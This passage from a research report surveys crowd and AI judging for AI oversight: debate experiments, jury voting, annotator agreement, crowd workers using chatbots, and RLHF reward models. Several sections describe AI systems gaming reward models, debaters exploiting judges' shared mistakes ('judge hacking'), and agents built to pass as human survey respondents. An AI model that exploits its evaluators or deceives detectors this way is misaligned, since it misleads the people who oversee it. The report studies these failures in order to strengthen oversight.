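Most of the judges in those experiments worked alone. A panel could do better than a single judge if its members are each right more often than not and make different mistakes, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires. Members can answer separately and have a program combine their answers, or they can discuss the question first.

### Rating news stories from the headline

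Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested the first approach on material that professionals find difficult. Facebook gave them 207 news articles, which its software had picked because they dealt with politics or health, were spreading widely or looked likely to be false. Because Facebook supplied the articles, the researchers could not make the test easier by choosing the items themselves.

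The team hired 1,128 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each person read the headline and opening lines of 20 articles and rated each article on seven scales related to accuracy. Half of the participants also saw the publisher's web domain. Separately, three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

All three fact-checkers chose the same category for only 49 per cent of the articles, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62. The researchers used that correlation as the benchmark for the crowd, weighting Democrats and Republicans equally. With eight raters per article who knew the publisher, the crowd's average rating had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not statistically different from the benchmark. With 22 raters, the correlation was 0.66, above the benchmark.

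This comparison slightly overstates the crowd's agreement with fact-checkers, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one fact-checker's ratings and so is easier to agree with. If the three ratings vary by similar amounts, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies a correlation of about 0.57 with a typical fact-checker, a little below the 0.62 between two fact-checkers. That is still impressive for people who had read only a headline and a few lines, and MIT News put the cost at about $0.90 per story.

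The results were less impressive when articles were sorted into true and not true. With 26 raters per article, the crowd matched the fact-checkers' majority verdict on 83 per cent of the articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous, and on 74 per cent of the rest.

The raters did no research, so they must have relied on what they already knew and on how credible the story and its publisher seemed. That works when false stories tend to look false. But RLHF based on such ratings would reward a model for writing false stories that look ordinary.

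### Voting after a debate

Carro and colleagues gave their judges more information in a 2026 study of ten scientific and technical topics that many people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each question over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The final sample was 507 people recruited through Prolific, each of whom took part in only one session.

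A judge first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two specific statements, each fitting one of the general ones, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. After reading a debate between the specific statements, the judge chose again. Judges rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The researchers kept the numbers of judges with correct and mistaken general beliefs roughly equal by randomly dropping some of the larger group where necessary.

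The last column below gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the final scores. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because they are calculated as if all judgements were independent, although some judges read the same debate.

| | Number | Right before | Right after | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 38–60% |
| Debate, one judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 47–67% |
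| Debate, before talking with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 54–71% |
| Debate, before talking with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 45–63% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 51–73% |
| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 54–75% |

The main result for single judges is a rise in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Of the 92 judges, 19 switched to the right answer and four switched away from it, so the debate helped overall. But the interval for the final score includes 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The starting score was also unusually low, because about half the judges held a mistaken general belief and only 20 per cent of those judges started with the right specific answer. If they had dropped that belief and guessed at random, the group's average would have risen too.

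The judges in the third and fourth rows also read a debate and answered alone before any discussion, so their answers help to settle whether debate improves accuracy. Across all 324 people who answered alone after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent (interval 53 to 64). Debate therefore probably helps, but by about ten points rather than 16.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Single judges finished nine points higher after a debate than after a consultancy, but the margin of error on that gap is about 15 points either way. The two methods differed more clearly in how judges' confidence related to their accuracy. After a consultancy, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell slightly.

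These scores are far below the 84 and 88 per cent that judges reached in the debates about hidden stories, where software marked the quotations as genuine. Here the judges were told not to look anything up, so they had to rely on the debaters' claims for any fact.

The results may also depend on the choice of questions. In all ten topics, the true general statement is that the technology or discovery exists, or that scientists are making progress towards it. The debater defending that statement can cite an example, such as the Concorde, that the opponent has to explain away. Debate might help less if the truth were that something had not been achieved. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

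Carro and colleagues formed the 72 groups of three afterwards, from people who had read the same debate, and calculated what each group would have decided by majority vote. If judges who are right 58.6 per cent of the time err independently, a majority of three should be right 62.8 per cent of the time. The calculated majorities were right 62.5 per cent of the time. With only 72 groups, such a close match is partly chance, but it suggests that voting added about four points and that most of the rise shown in the table came from reading the debate.

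Weighted voting adds up the confidence behind each answer. If two judges choose the first statement with confidence 40 and 30, and a third chooses the second with confidence 90, the second wins by 90 to 70. Weighting changes the result only when the dissenting judge is more confident than the other two combined. It raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47, which is too small a change to show that it helps. Weighting could plausibly help, since judges in the researchers' pooled sample who reported a confidence of at least 75 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges.

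Accuracy also varied widely around the average of 65.3 per cent. In half of the groups, most members started with the correct general belief, and those groups were right 86 per cent of the time under weighted voting. The other groups were right only 44 per cent of the time, even after a debate in which one side argued for the truth. A developer who hires judges from a population with a common misconception should expect accuracy closer to 44 per cent.

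### Talking before answering

Discussion could in principle correct such a misconception if one member knows better and can explain why, but it could also spread the misconception to that member. Mercier and Claidière point out in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that voting depends on diverse and independent opinions, and discussion tends to make opinions less so, yet small-group discussion has made individuals more accurate.

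In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges became more confident after discussion but not more accurate. After reading the debate and answering, 127 people joined online chat rooms of two to four judges for three to ten minutes. A researcher posted neutral prompts so that everyone took part. Before the discussion 80 people had the right answer, and afterwards 79 did. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

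An earlier and much larger experiment had a very different result. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, had 5,180 people at a live event estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first wrote down answers to eight questions, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

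The researchers analysed the 280 groups with complete records. The average of four group answers, from 20 people, had 49 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. A second attempt without discussion reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 per cent.

Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules the groups might have used, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. The real groups did better than all of them. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory and asked them how they had reached agreement. Participants most strongly endorsed the explanation that they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

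Discussion improved on averaging people's separate answers only when several groups were pooled. One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's separate first answers, and two groups' answers were no more accurate than those of ten people. Discussion made members of the same group more alike but drove different groups further apart, so the groups' errors could still cancel out. Five revised answers from five different groups, when pooled, were also more accurate than the first answers of the whole crowd. For a developer, this favours using several small panels, with no communication between them, over one large panel.

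Two differences may explain why discussion helped in one experiment and not in the other. First, people estimating a height can share facts that the others lack, such as the height of a similar building, whereas Carro and colleagues' judges had all just read the same debate on an unfamiliar topic and had little to tell one another. Second, averaging estimates cancels some of the error, because some are too high and others too low, but it cannot correct a choice between two statements when most of the group believes the wrong one.

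Discussion can make answers worse on questions that most people get wrong. The psychologist Asher Koriat reported in 2015 that when pairs of people discussed two-choice questions, they improved on the questions that most individuals got right and did worse on those that most got wrong. Discussion, like voting, strengthened whichever answer was already more popular. This may happen even when people don't talk. In a 2011 experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, participants who only saw one another's estimates converged without becoming more accurate as a group.

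These results suggest that judges should record an answer and their confidence before they talk, as they did in both experiments with discussion groups. The developer then still has the independent votes if the discussion spreads a mistake.

### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgements from AI judges, which are cheap enough to test in every combination. The models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the researchers instructed each one to adopt either the correct or the mistaken general belief. They built panels of three and seven judges in which one side had a majority of one. Half of the panels had a mistaken majority, so overall scores were bound to start near 50 per cent.

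With three copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, the accuracy of majority voting rose from 50.5 to 53.8 per cent after a debate, and that of weighted voting from 52.5 to 55.3 per cent. Neither gain was statistically significant. Panels were right 95 per cent of the time when the majority was correct and 12 per cent when it was mistaken. Panels of seven did not do significantly better.

Weighting by confidence has a weakness with these judges, because a model's confidence depended mainly on whether its answer fitted the belief it had been given. Fitting that belief added about ten points to confidence, while being right added only 3.5. Judges with a mistaken belief were therefore less confident when they answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly. The instructions may have caused this, because telling a model to take a position could lead it to express more confidence in that position.

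Discussion among copies of the same model did not help, and requiring them to agree lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent, almost entirely because panels with a correct majority lost right answers. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, since the researchers counted the 4 per cent of panels that never agreed as wrong.

In panels that did not have to agree, the researchers also tracked what happened to judges who were outnumbered after the debate. They did this only for AI judges, so the figures below do not describe people.

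| Panel of AI judges | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who were corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among copies of one model, judges with the right answer were more likely to give way to a mistaken majority than judges with the wrong answer were to accept correction, though the difference could be due to chance. In panels that mixed five models, each with its own demographic profile, the pattern reversed, and for panels of seven the reversal was too large to be due to chance. Judges in those panels were right 61.3 per cent of the time before the debate, 58.3 per cent after it, and 64.3 per cent after discussion, so half of the gain from discussion only made up for the drop during the debate.

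Carro and colleagues treat these findings about diversity as preliminary. They changed the models and the profiles together, so they cannot tell which mattered. The reversal may also have occurred because the instruction to hold a mistaken belief worked least well in the varied panels, and judges who only partly held the belief would have been easier to correct.

Different models also tend to give similar verdicts. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes *Jury-on-Demand*, a system that selects and weights AI judges separately for each item and outperformed fixed panels. The paper reports correlations of around 0.7 to 0.8 among strong judges from several companies and suggests this as one reason small fixed panels did poorly. If the judges' errors were that strongly correlated, any number of them would be worth at most 1.4 independent judges. The true limit is probably higher, because accurate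 judges also give similar scores.

Mixed panels of people and models have not solved the problem either. In one condition of an experiment by Carro and colleagues, 105 people each discussed the question with two AI judges, one arguing for each answer. The number of people who were right rose from 57 to 60 after the discussion, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Juries against a debater who looks for weaknesses

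In all of these experiments, nobody had designed the arguments to exploit the judges' particular mistakes. Training a model to win debates rewards it for exploiting such mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models trained on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge learned to exploit that judge. Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this problem judge hacking and proposed diverse juries to reduce it.

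Adding jurors makes it harder for a dishonest debater to exploit judges' mistakes, provided the jurors make different mistakes. Suppose that an argument contains 1,000 steps and that each juror misjudges one step in 20. A debater who knows a single judge's weaknesses can exploit about 50 steps. If three jurors' mistakes are unrelated, a majority misjudges only about seven steps. With nine such jurors, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that a majority misjudges any step at all. But if 1 per cent of the steps mislead nearly everyone, the debater can still exploit those ten steps, however large the jury is.

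Jurors who seem different can still make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested three small models from different companies and found that all of them favoured whichever argument came first. When not instructed to hold any belief, one model was right 83 per cent of the time if the correct argument came first and 42 per cent if it came second. A debater could beat a jury of these three models by speaking first. People of different ages, countries and politics may likewise share a weakness for fluent writing or precise-looking numbers.

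Carro and colleagues present their panels as early evidence on the proposal, but acknowledge that they did not test it against such an opponent. Their debaters argued for assigned statements and never learned how the judges had voted. An adequate test would let debaters choose their claims and practise on some judges from a pool, then measure how often they could convince other judges from that pool of a false claim. It would also need expert-verified answers and include some questions where the impressive-sounding claim is false.

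The right comparison is between varied and uniform juries of the same size, since a larger jury also removes random mistakes. Researchers could choose the varied jury by testing candidates on questions with known answers and picking people who miss different ones. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, each kind of jury would have to decide about 350 debates. With three jurors per debate and one debate per person, that comes to about 2,100 people, four times as many as in the whole 2026 study by Carro and colleagues.

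## Comparisons of crowd workers with experts and with AI annotators

The experiments on oversight mostly scored judges against an answer key. Many jobs that developers give to crowd workers, such as deciding whether a speech is emotional or how serious a translation mistake is, have no answer key. For these jobs, researchers measure how often different annotators (the people or models that label the items) give the same label. They have long compared crowd workers with experts this way, and they now also compare crowd workers with the AI models that could replace them.

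### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who mark nearly everything "no" will usually agree even if they read carelessly. Krippendorff's alpha, written α, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

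To find the expected disagreement, put all the labels from both annotators into one pool and calculate how often two labels drawn at random would differ. Perfect agreement gives an α of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Here are two pairs of annotators who each label 100 texts and agree on 90 of them:

| | Both labels common | One label dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 1 |
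| Both say no | 45 | 89 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 50% | 11% |
| α | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The low score in the second column reflects a real failure to agree. At least one annotator said yes to 11 texts, but both said yes to only one of them. If "yes" means that an AI output is dangerous, the two annotators almost never flag the same output.

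The same thing happens in real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people look for commercial issues in texts from a study of lobbying and diplomacy. The three annotators agreed 90 per cent of the time on average, but α was only 0.37. With 100 texts and a rare label, changing a single answer can change α a lot.

Annotators can agree on an answer that conflicts with the answer key. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, one particular person or anyone of a certain kind. The instructions classed words such as "everyone" as plural, but many participants put them in the "anyone" category, apparently because the statements applied to everybody or because "everyone" takes a singular verb. These answers were scored as wrong. Hartmann later concluded that the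 instructions were inconsistent and revised the categories, so the key was at least partly at fault.

### How many non-experts equal an expert

In simple language tasks, a few crowd workers can replace an expert. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?*, gave Mechanical Turk workers five tasks that experts had already done. In one, workers rated how strongly headlines expressed emotions such as anger and joy. On average, it took the combined ratings of about four workers to agree with the experts as well as a single expert did. In another, workers picked the right meaning of "president" in a sentence. Their majority answer differed from the experts' key only once, and in that case the key was wrong. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), findings like these led researchers to use crowds widely to build training data.

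Any fluent reader can do these tasks. The workers' mistakes are mostly lapses or differences in how they use a scale, and averaging removes much of both. Hartmann's task is harder because annotators have to learn a three-way distinction from a 250-word explanation. Each of 73 people labelled 48 comments. Crowd workers got about 69 per cent right, whether or not they claimed expertise in English. Seven local students with good marks in linguistics got 81 per cent, but with so few students the difference could be due to chance.

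Hartmann also took a majority vote among the students and the self-described experts, with about a dozen votes per comment. The majority was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the average voter, evidently because the voters made different mistakes.

Combining crowd workers' votes doesn't help if the workers have no useful evidence to judge by. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked untrained evaluators whether a person or a model had written stories, news articles and recipes. When the model was GPT-3, the evaluators did no better than chance, and brief training raised their accuracy to 55 per cent at most. They often relied on grammar, spelling and style, which no longer distinguished human writing from the model's.

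Some questions need knowledge that takes years to acquire. In 2023 Rein, Hou and colleagues published GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists who had, or were working towards, a doctorate in the question's field answered 65 per cent correctly. Similarly qualified people from other fields answered 34 per cent correctly, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The gap is this large partly because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and the others got wrong. But carelessness and haste, the usual explanations for bad crowd work, do not account for it.

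The number of non-experts needed to replace one expert depends on why the non-experts make mistakes. Four were enough to label emotions in headlines, and Allen and colleagues needed about eight to match the agreement between fact-checkers. There may be no such number for GPQA, because the non-experts' average accuracy of 34 per cent does not show how often the right option was the most popular one.

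### Replacing the crowd with a model

In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli published an early case for replacing crowd workers with AI. They had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers label tweets and news articles for features such as topic and stance. ChatGPT matched the labels of trained annotators about 25 percentage points more often than the workers did. It was also more consistent than either group, but they measured its consistency by comparing two runs of the same model, which can repeat the same mistakes.

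That study treated the trained annotators' labels as correct. Nakamura and colleagues dropped this assumption and tested only whether models agree with people as well as people agree with one another. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models and three human coders labelled all the texts using the same written instructions. The coders did not discuss difficult cases.

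In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, their average α was 0.61. Agreement between models and coders ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse. In the other seven studies, the coders' average α was 0.28, and the same 12 models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

Nakamura and colleagues then recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study. On these texts, the average α was 0.33 between models and coders and 0.20 between crowd workers and coders. The models agreed with the coders more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 studies. Both averages are low because half of the texts were those the models had disagreed on most.

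For two of the studies, political scientists who specialised in the subject labelled the same 20 texts. The table gives raw agreement.

| | Texts on which the models agreed | Texts that divided the models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and specialist | 93% | 60% |
| Coder and coder | 93% | 60% |
| Model and model | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd worker and crowd worker | 60% | 66% |
| Coder and specialist | 90% | 56% |
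| Model and specialist | 90% | 56% |
| Crowd worker and specialist | 68% | 66% |

Crowd workers did much worse than all other annotators on the easy texts. On the contested texts, they agreed with the specialists slightly more often than the models did. This difference may not be meaningful, because each study had only ten contested texts and raw agreement is high whenever two groups favour the same label.

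The study has several weaknesses. The three coders were its authors, doctoral students who had not practiced with the instructions and knew the hypothesis. A trained team would probably have agreed with one another more, which would have been harder for the models to match. GPT-5.5 also helped write the instructions and was one of the 13 models that followed them. Nakamura and colleagues addressed some of these concerns by using three more datasets that came with their own expert-written instructions. One of these datasets had 12 categories instead of two. The strongest models again agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

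### Unclear instructions or missing knowledge

Models and coders had trouble with the same texts. In the seven studies with better agreement, models matched a coder 89 per cent of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other, and 66 per cent of the time when they did not. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the texts and the instructions, and argue that a model is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a person.

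One of their tests supports this explanation. When they rewrote the instructions for one task, the coders' α rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The same coders labelled the same texts both times, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity. But α also rose among crowd workers, from 0.05 to 0.36, and those who got the new instructions had not used the old ones. These groups had only 12 and 10 members, but the result suggests that a developer with inconsistent labels should rewrite the instructions before looking for better workers. Workers' education, political knowledge and time spent did not reliably predict how well they agreed with the coders.

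Better instructions would not have helped the non-experts on GPQA, because they lacked the necessary knowledge. Nakamura and colleagues propose having people review the texts on which models disagree, but this would miss any text on which all the models make the same mistake. On the easy texts in the table, the models agreed with one another 99 per cent of the time and with the specialists 90 per cent of the time, so this review would have missed at least some of the differences from the specialists.

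### Where models do better and worse

On Hartmann's task, which had an answer key, the models clearly beat the crowd. The best of more than 40 model configurations got 94.5 per cent right, well above the human vote, and only one of the 73 people did better. Picking the best configuration after seeing the scores makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, also found that models came closer than students to a trained linguist's labels for emotional and moral language in TED talks. Only one linguist provided the labels, so the models may partly have matched that person's habits.

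Models do worse when they have to find the errors themselves. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four models with professional annotators who marked every mistake in a translation and recorded its type and severity. On a public dataset with two language pairs, the professionals' overall quality scores agreed significantly better with one another than with the scores of any model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did as well as the professionals on Chinese to English. Even the professionals' agreement was well below an α of 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing tentative conclusions.

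Almaghout and colleagues measured how far the passages that annotators marked as errors overlapped, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Two professionals scored 0.51, while a model and a professional scored between 0.39 and 0.44. The gap was small for mistranslations, where the models scored 0.32 to 0.37 against 0.37 for the professionals, but large for minor errors, where they scored 0.12 to 0.17 against 0.33. This weakness is serious because once AI systems make few major errors, the minor ones distinguish a good system from a better one.

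Almaghout and colleagues ran two of the models with reasoning turned off and a third with it set low, so stronger settings might narrow the gap. Their task also required a model to search several paragraphs and decide what counted as a mistake, whereas the political science tasks required one yes-or-no answer about a text. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, likewise found AI judges unreliable at predicting how people rated replies in long conversations. All three work for Upwork, which earns its money from human freelancers.

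### Crowd workers who use models

All these comparisons assume that a crowd worker's label comes from a person. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used AI. In June 2023, the researchers paid workers to summarise medical abstracts, then used a classifier to detect summaries written by ChatGPT. They had trained it on ChatGPT's summaries and on summaries that workers had written before ChatGPT existed. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 per cent) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 of them (33 per cent) as at least 98 per cent likely.

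Keystroke records, which the classifier had not used, supported the estimate. The classifier classed all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human. Of the 13 summaries that contained pasted text but shared little wording with the abstract, it classed ten as AI-written. The sample was small, however, and the margin of error on the higher figure runs from 31 to 61 per cent.

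The next month, the team and Prolific tested ways of preventing AI use by dividing 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of the task (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). Estimated AI use was 27.6 per cent without restrictions. It fell to 15.9 per cent when the researchers asked workers directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image so that its text could not be copied. However, blocking copying and pasting also removes one of the best signs of AI use, and workers who received the direct request included fewer of the key terms in their summaries.

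More recent figures differ widely between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. They flagged respondents for suspected AI use if they copied survey text and pasted in other text, pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8 per cent of respondents on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and some of the admissions on Mechanical Turk may have been random clicks.

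When the researchers asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged none as AI users, compared with four earlier, but the difference could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5 per cent of respondents still seemed to have used AI, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Asking respondents whom they would like to have dinner with worked surprisingly well for detecting AI use. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist, often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 respondents.

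Mechanical Turk has since closed, and the 8 per cent figure for Prolific may already be out of date, because Xu and Malkin collected their data before browser agents, programs that can fill in a web page by themselves, were widely available. They later tested several of these agents, which often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer. Agents set up to deceive are much harder to catch. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that detectors easily spotted simple uses of AI but did little better than chance when agents imitated a whole respondent. Combining several traces of the agents' behaviour improved detection, although careful prompting can hide individual traces.

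### Human labels as a check on AI

Workers who consult a model may well produce better work. In the Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40 per cent of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31 per cent for the others. But consulting a model is harmful when the developer uses the labels to check a model. A developer who only wants accurate labels might not mind, though asking the model directly would be simpler.

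Suppose a developer compares an AI judge with the majority of five workers on two-option questions, and each worker is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the judge. The majority then catches 84 per cent of the judge's errors. If each worker instead has a 30 per cent chance of copying the answer from the model that serves as the judge, a worker is right only 49 per cent of the time on the questions the judge gets wrong, and the majority catches 48 per cent of the errors. Even if only 8 per cent copy, as on Prolific, the majority catches 76 per cent. The developer would see the workers agree with the judge more often and might conclude that the judge had improved.

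Workers might use a different model from the one under test, but this would help only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Copying is also harder to detect in preference labeling. The methods used to catch the summary writers and survey respondents depend heavily on pasted text, but here a worker can photograph two answers, ask a chatbot which is better and click its choice without pasting anything.

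Comparing workers' labels with a model's can reveal some cases of workers passing their tasks to a model. On texts where the models in Nakamura and colleagues' study nearly always agreed, crowd workers matched them only 68 per cent of the time, so most of those workers cannot have been using a capable model. The comparison fails on tasks where honest workers and models would agree anyway. For those tasks, a developer would need questions that people find easy and current models get wrong, which become harder to find as models improve.

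## Records of AI systems trained on crowd judgements

A wrong crowd label spoils one measurement if the developer only uses it to evaluate a model, but training on it can reproduce the mistake in answers to questions no labeller saw. Most of the evidence on this comes from papers in which companies describe their own systems. These papers document who judged what and how the trained model behaved. They are best read as case records, because a company rarely trains a second model on different labels to find out what effect the first set had.

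### The early datasets

Four papers from 2017 to 2022 established the method of training AI systems on crowd judgements, and most of them describe their labellers in detail. They are now historical records, since newer models have replaced all the systems in them.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which showed better behaviour. Each choice took three to five seconds. The researchers withheld the tasks' built-in scores from the training program, so they could use them to check the results. With 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score. In the Atari games, training on 5,500 human choices often worked about as well as training on 3,300 error-free choices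 generated from the real score.

The other three papers applied the method to language, which has no built-in score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn.

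| | Robots and games, 2017 | Reddit summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Anthropic's assistant, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | Contractors, number not given | At least 36 | About 40 | About 20 people supplied some 80% of the data |
| Comparisons | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | 64,832 | 33,207 prompts, with 4 to 9 outputs ranked for each | About 118,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harm |
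| Selection and training | One or two sentences describing the task | Paid training with researchers' feedback; weakest labellers dismissed | Screening test, written instructions, shared chat room | Spot checks of workers' writing, not of their labels; guidance in a chat channel |
| Agreement with each other | Not given | 72% | 73% | Not given |
| Agreement with researchers | Not given | 77% on a test subset, about 73% overall | Screening cut-off of about 75% | 63% |

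Two people who click at random agree half the time, so the agreement rates in Stiennon and colleagues' study, 72 per cent among labellers and 73 per cent among researchers, still leave a lot of disagreement. These figures allow a rough estimate of how often each person picked the better summary. Suppose that every pair has a better summary, and that labellers and researchers each pick it 83 per cent of the time, independently. Two of them would then agree about 72 per cent of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), close to both observed rates. A majority of three labellers would agree with a researcher about 78 per cent of the time. The observed figure was 77 per cent, up from 72 per cent for a single labeller.

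Voting helped about as much as it would have if the labellers had made independent mistakes. This estimate does not account for mistakes that labellers and researchers share. But the researchers usually bought only one label per comparison, because three labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of three pairs.

These "crowds" were small. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, reports that five of its 56 contractors supplied about half of the data. A model could easily pick up the habits of so few people. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT for this by hiring a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. The new group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the labellers also predicted the choices of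 the remaining fifth with 69.6 per cent accuracy, slightly below the 72.4 per cent for the labellers they were trained on. Both groups came from the same suppliers, however, so the test is weak evidence about people with very different backgrounds.

### How a reward model stretches a set of labels

A reward model lets developers use each human judgement many times. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, and their reward model then scored a million new summaries during training, about 15 for every comparison. It could score summaries that nobody had read because it had learned to detect features that tend to go with preferred summaries, such as covering the main point of the post.

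Training a reward model on workers' labels pools them much as a vote does, because other labels on similar outputs outweigh one labeller's mistake. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned only from the workers' choices. Removing doubtful labels can do harm. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers who often disagreed with the researchers did not help, and that leaving out low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly reports better summaries when the training data mixed labels with high and low agreement.

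Pooling judgements doesn't remove errors that raters share, and training makes these errors more frequent by searching for outputs with high scores. The effect is easiest to calculate when the model writes several answers and the program keeps the highest-scoring one, a simple method that Stiennon's and Bai's teams both used alongside reinforcement learning.

Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's answers are wrong in a way that raters like better than a right answer, and that the reward model copies the raters faithfully. If the program picks the best of 16 answers, the chance that at least one of them is of this kind is

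1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56 per cent

A weakness that affected one answer in 20 now determines more than half of the answers that users see, and 96 per cent when there are 64 answers to choose from. Reinforcement learning instead makes high-scoring answers more likely in future, but it also tends to increase the weakness's influence.

The reward model also adds its own errors. When people edited a summary to improve it, Stiennon's larger reward model scored the improved version higher 83 per cent of the time, almost as often as other people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 63 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for people, because it had exaggerated the human preference for longer summaries. The researchers also trained models to score higher on an early version of the reward model, and varied how strongly they did so. People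 liked the summaries more after mild training, but stronger training made the summaries worse, until higher scores went with lower human preference.

Bai and colleagues tested for this kind of overfitting by splitting their labels in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, a sign that the assistant was exploiting quirks of the first reward model. The test can find only errors specific to one half of the labels. It misses false statements that workers in both halves like, because both reward models will score them highly.

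Even accurate labels go out of date as a system's behaviour changes. Christiano and colleagues ran one experiment with error-free labels collected only at the start of training. A program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely, because the early clips did not cover its later behaviour. Bai and colleagues dealt with this problem by collecting new comparisons and retraining about once a week for five weeks, which improved their assistant considerably.

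A developer needs judgements for as long as the model keeps changing, but buying more of them at any one time helps only a little. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the reward model's size raised it by 1.8.

### What raters reward

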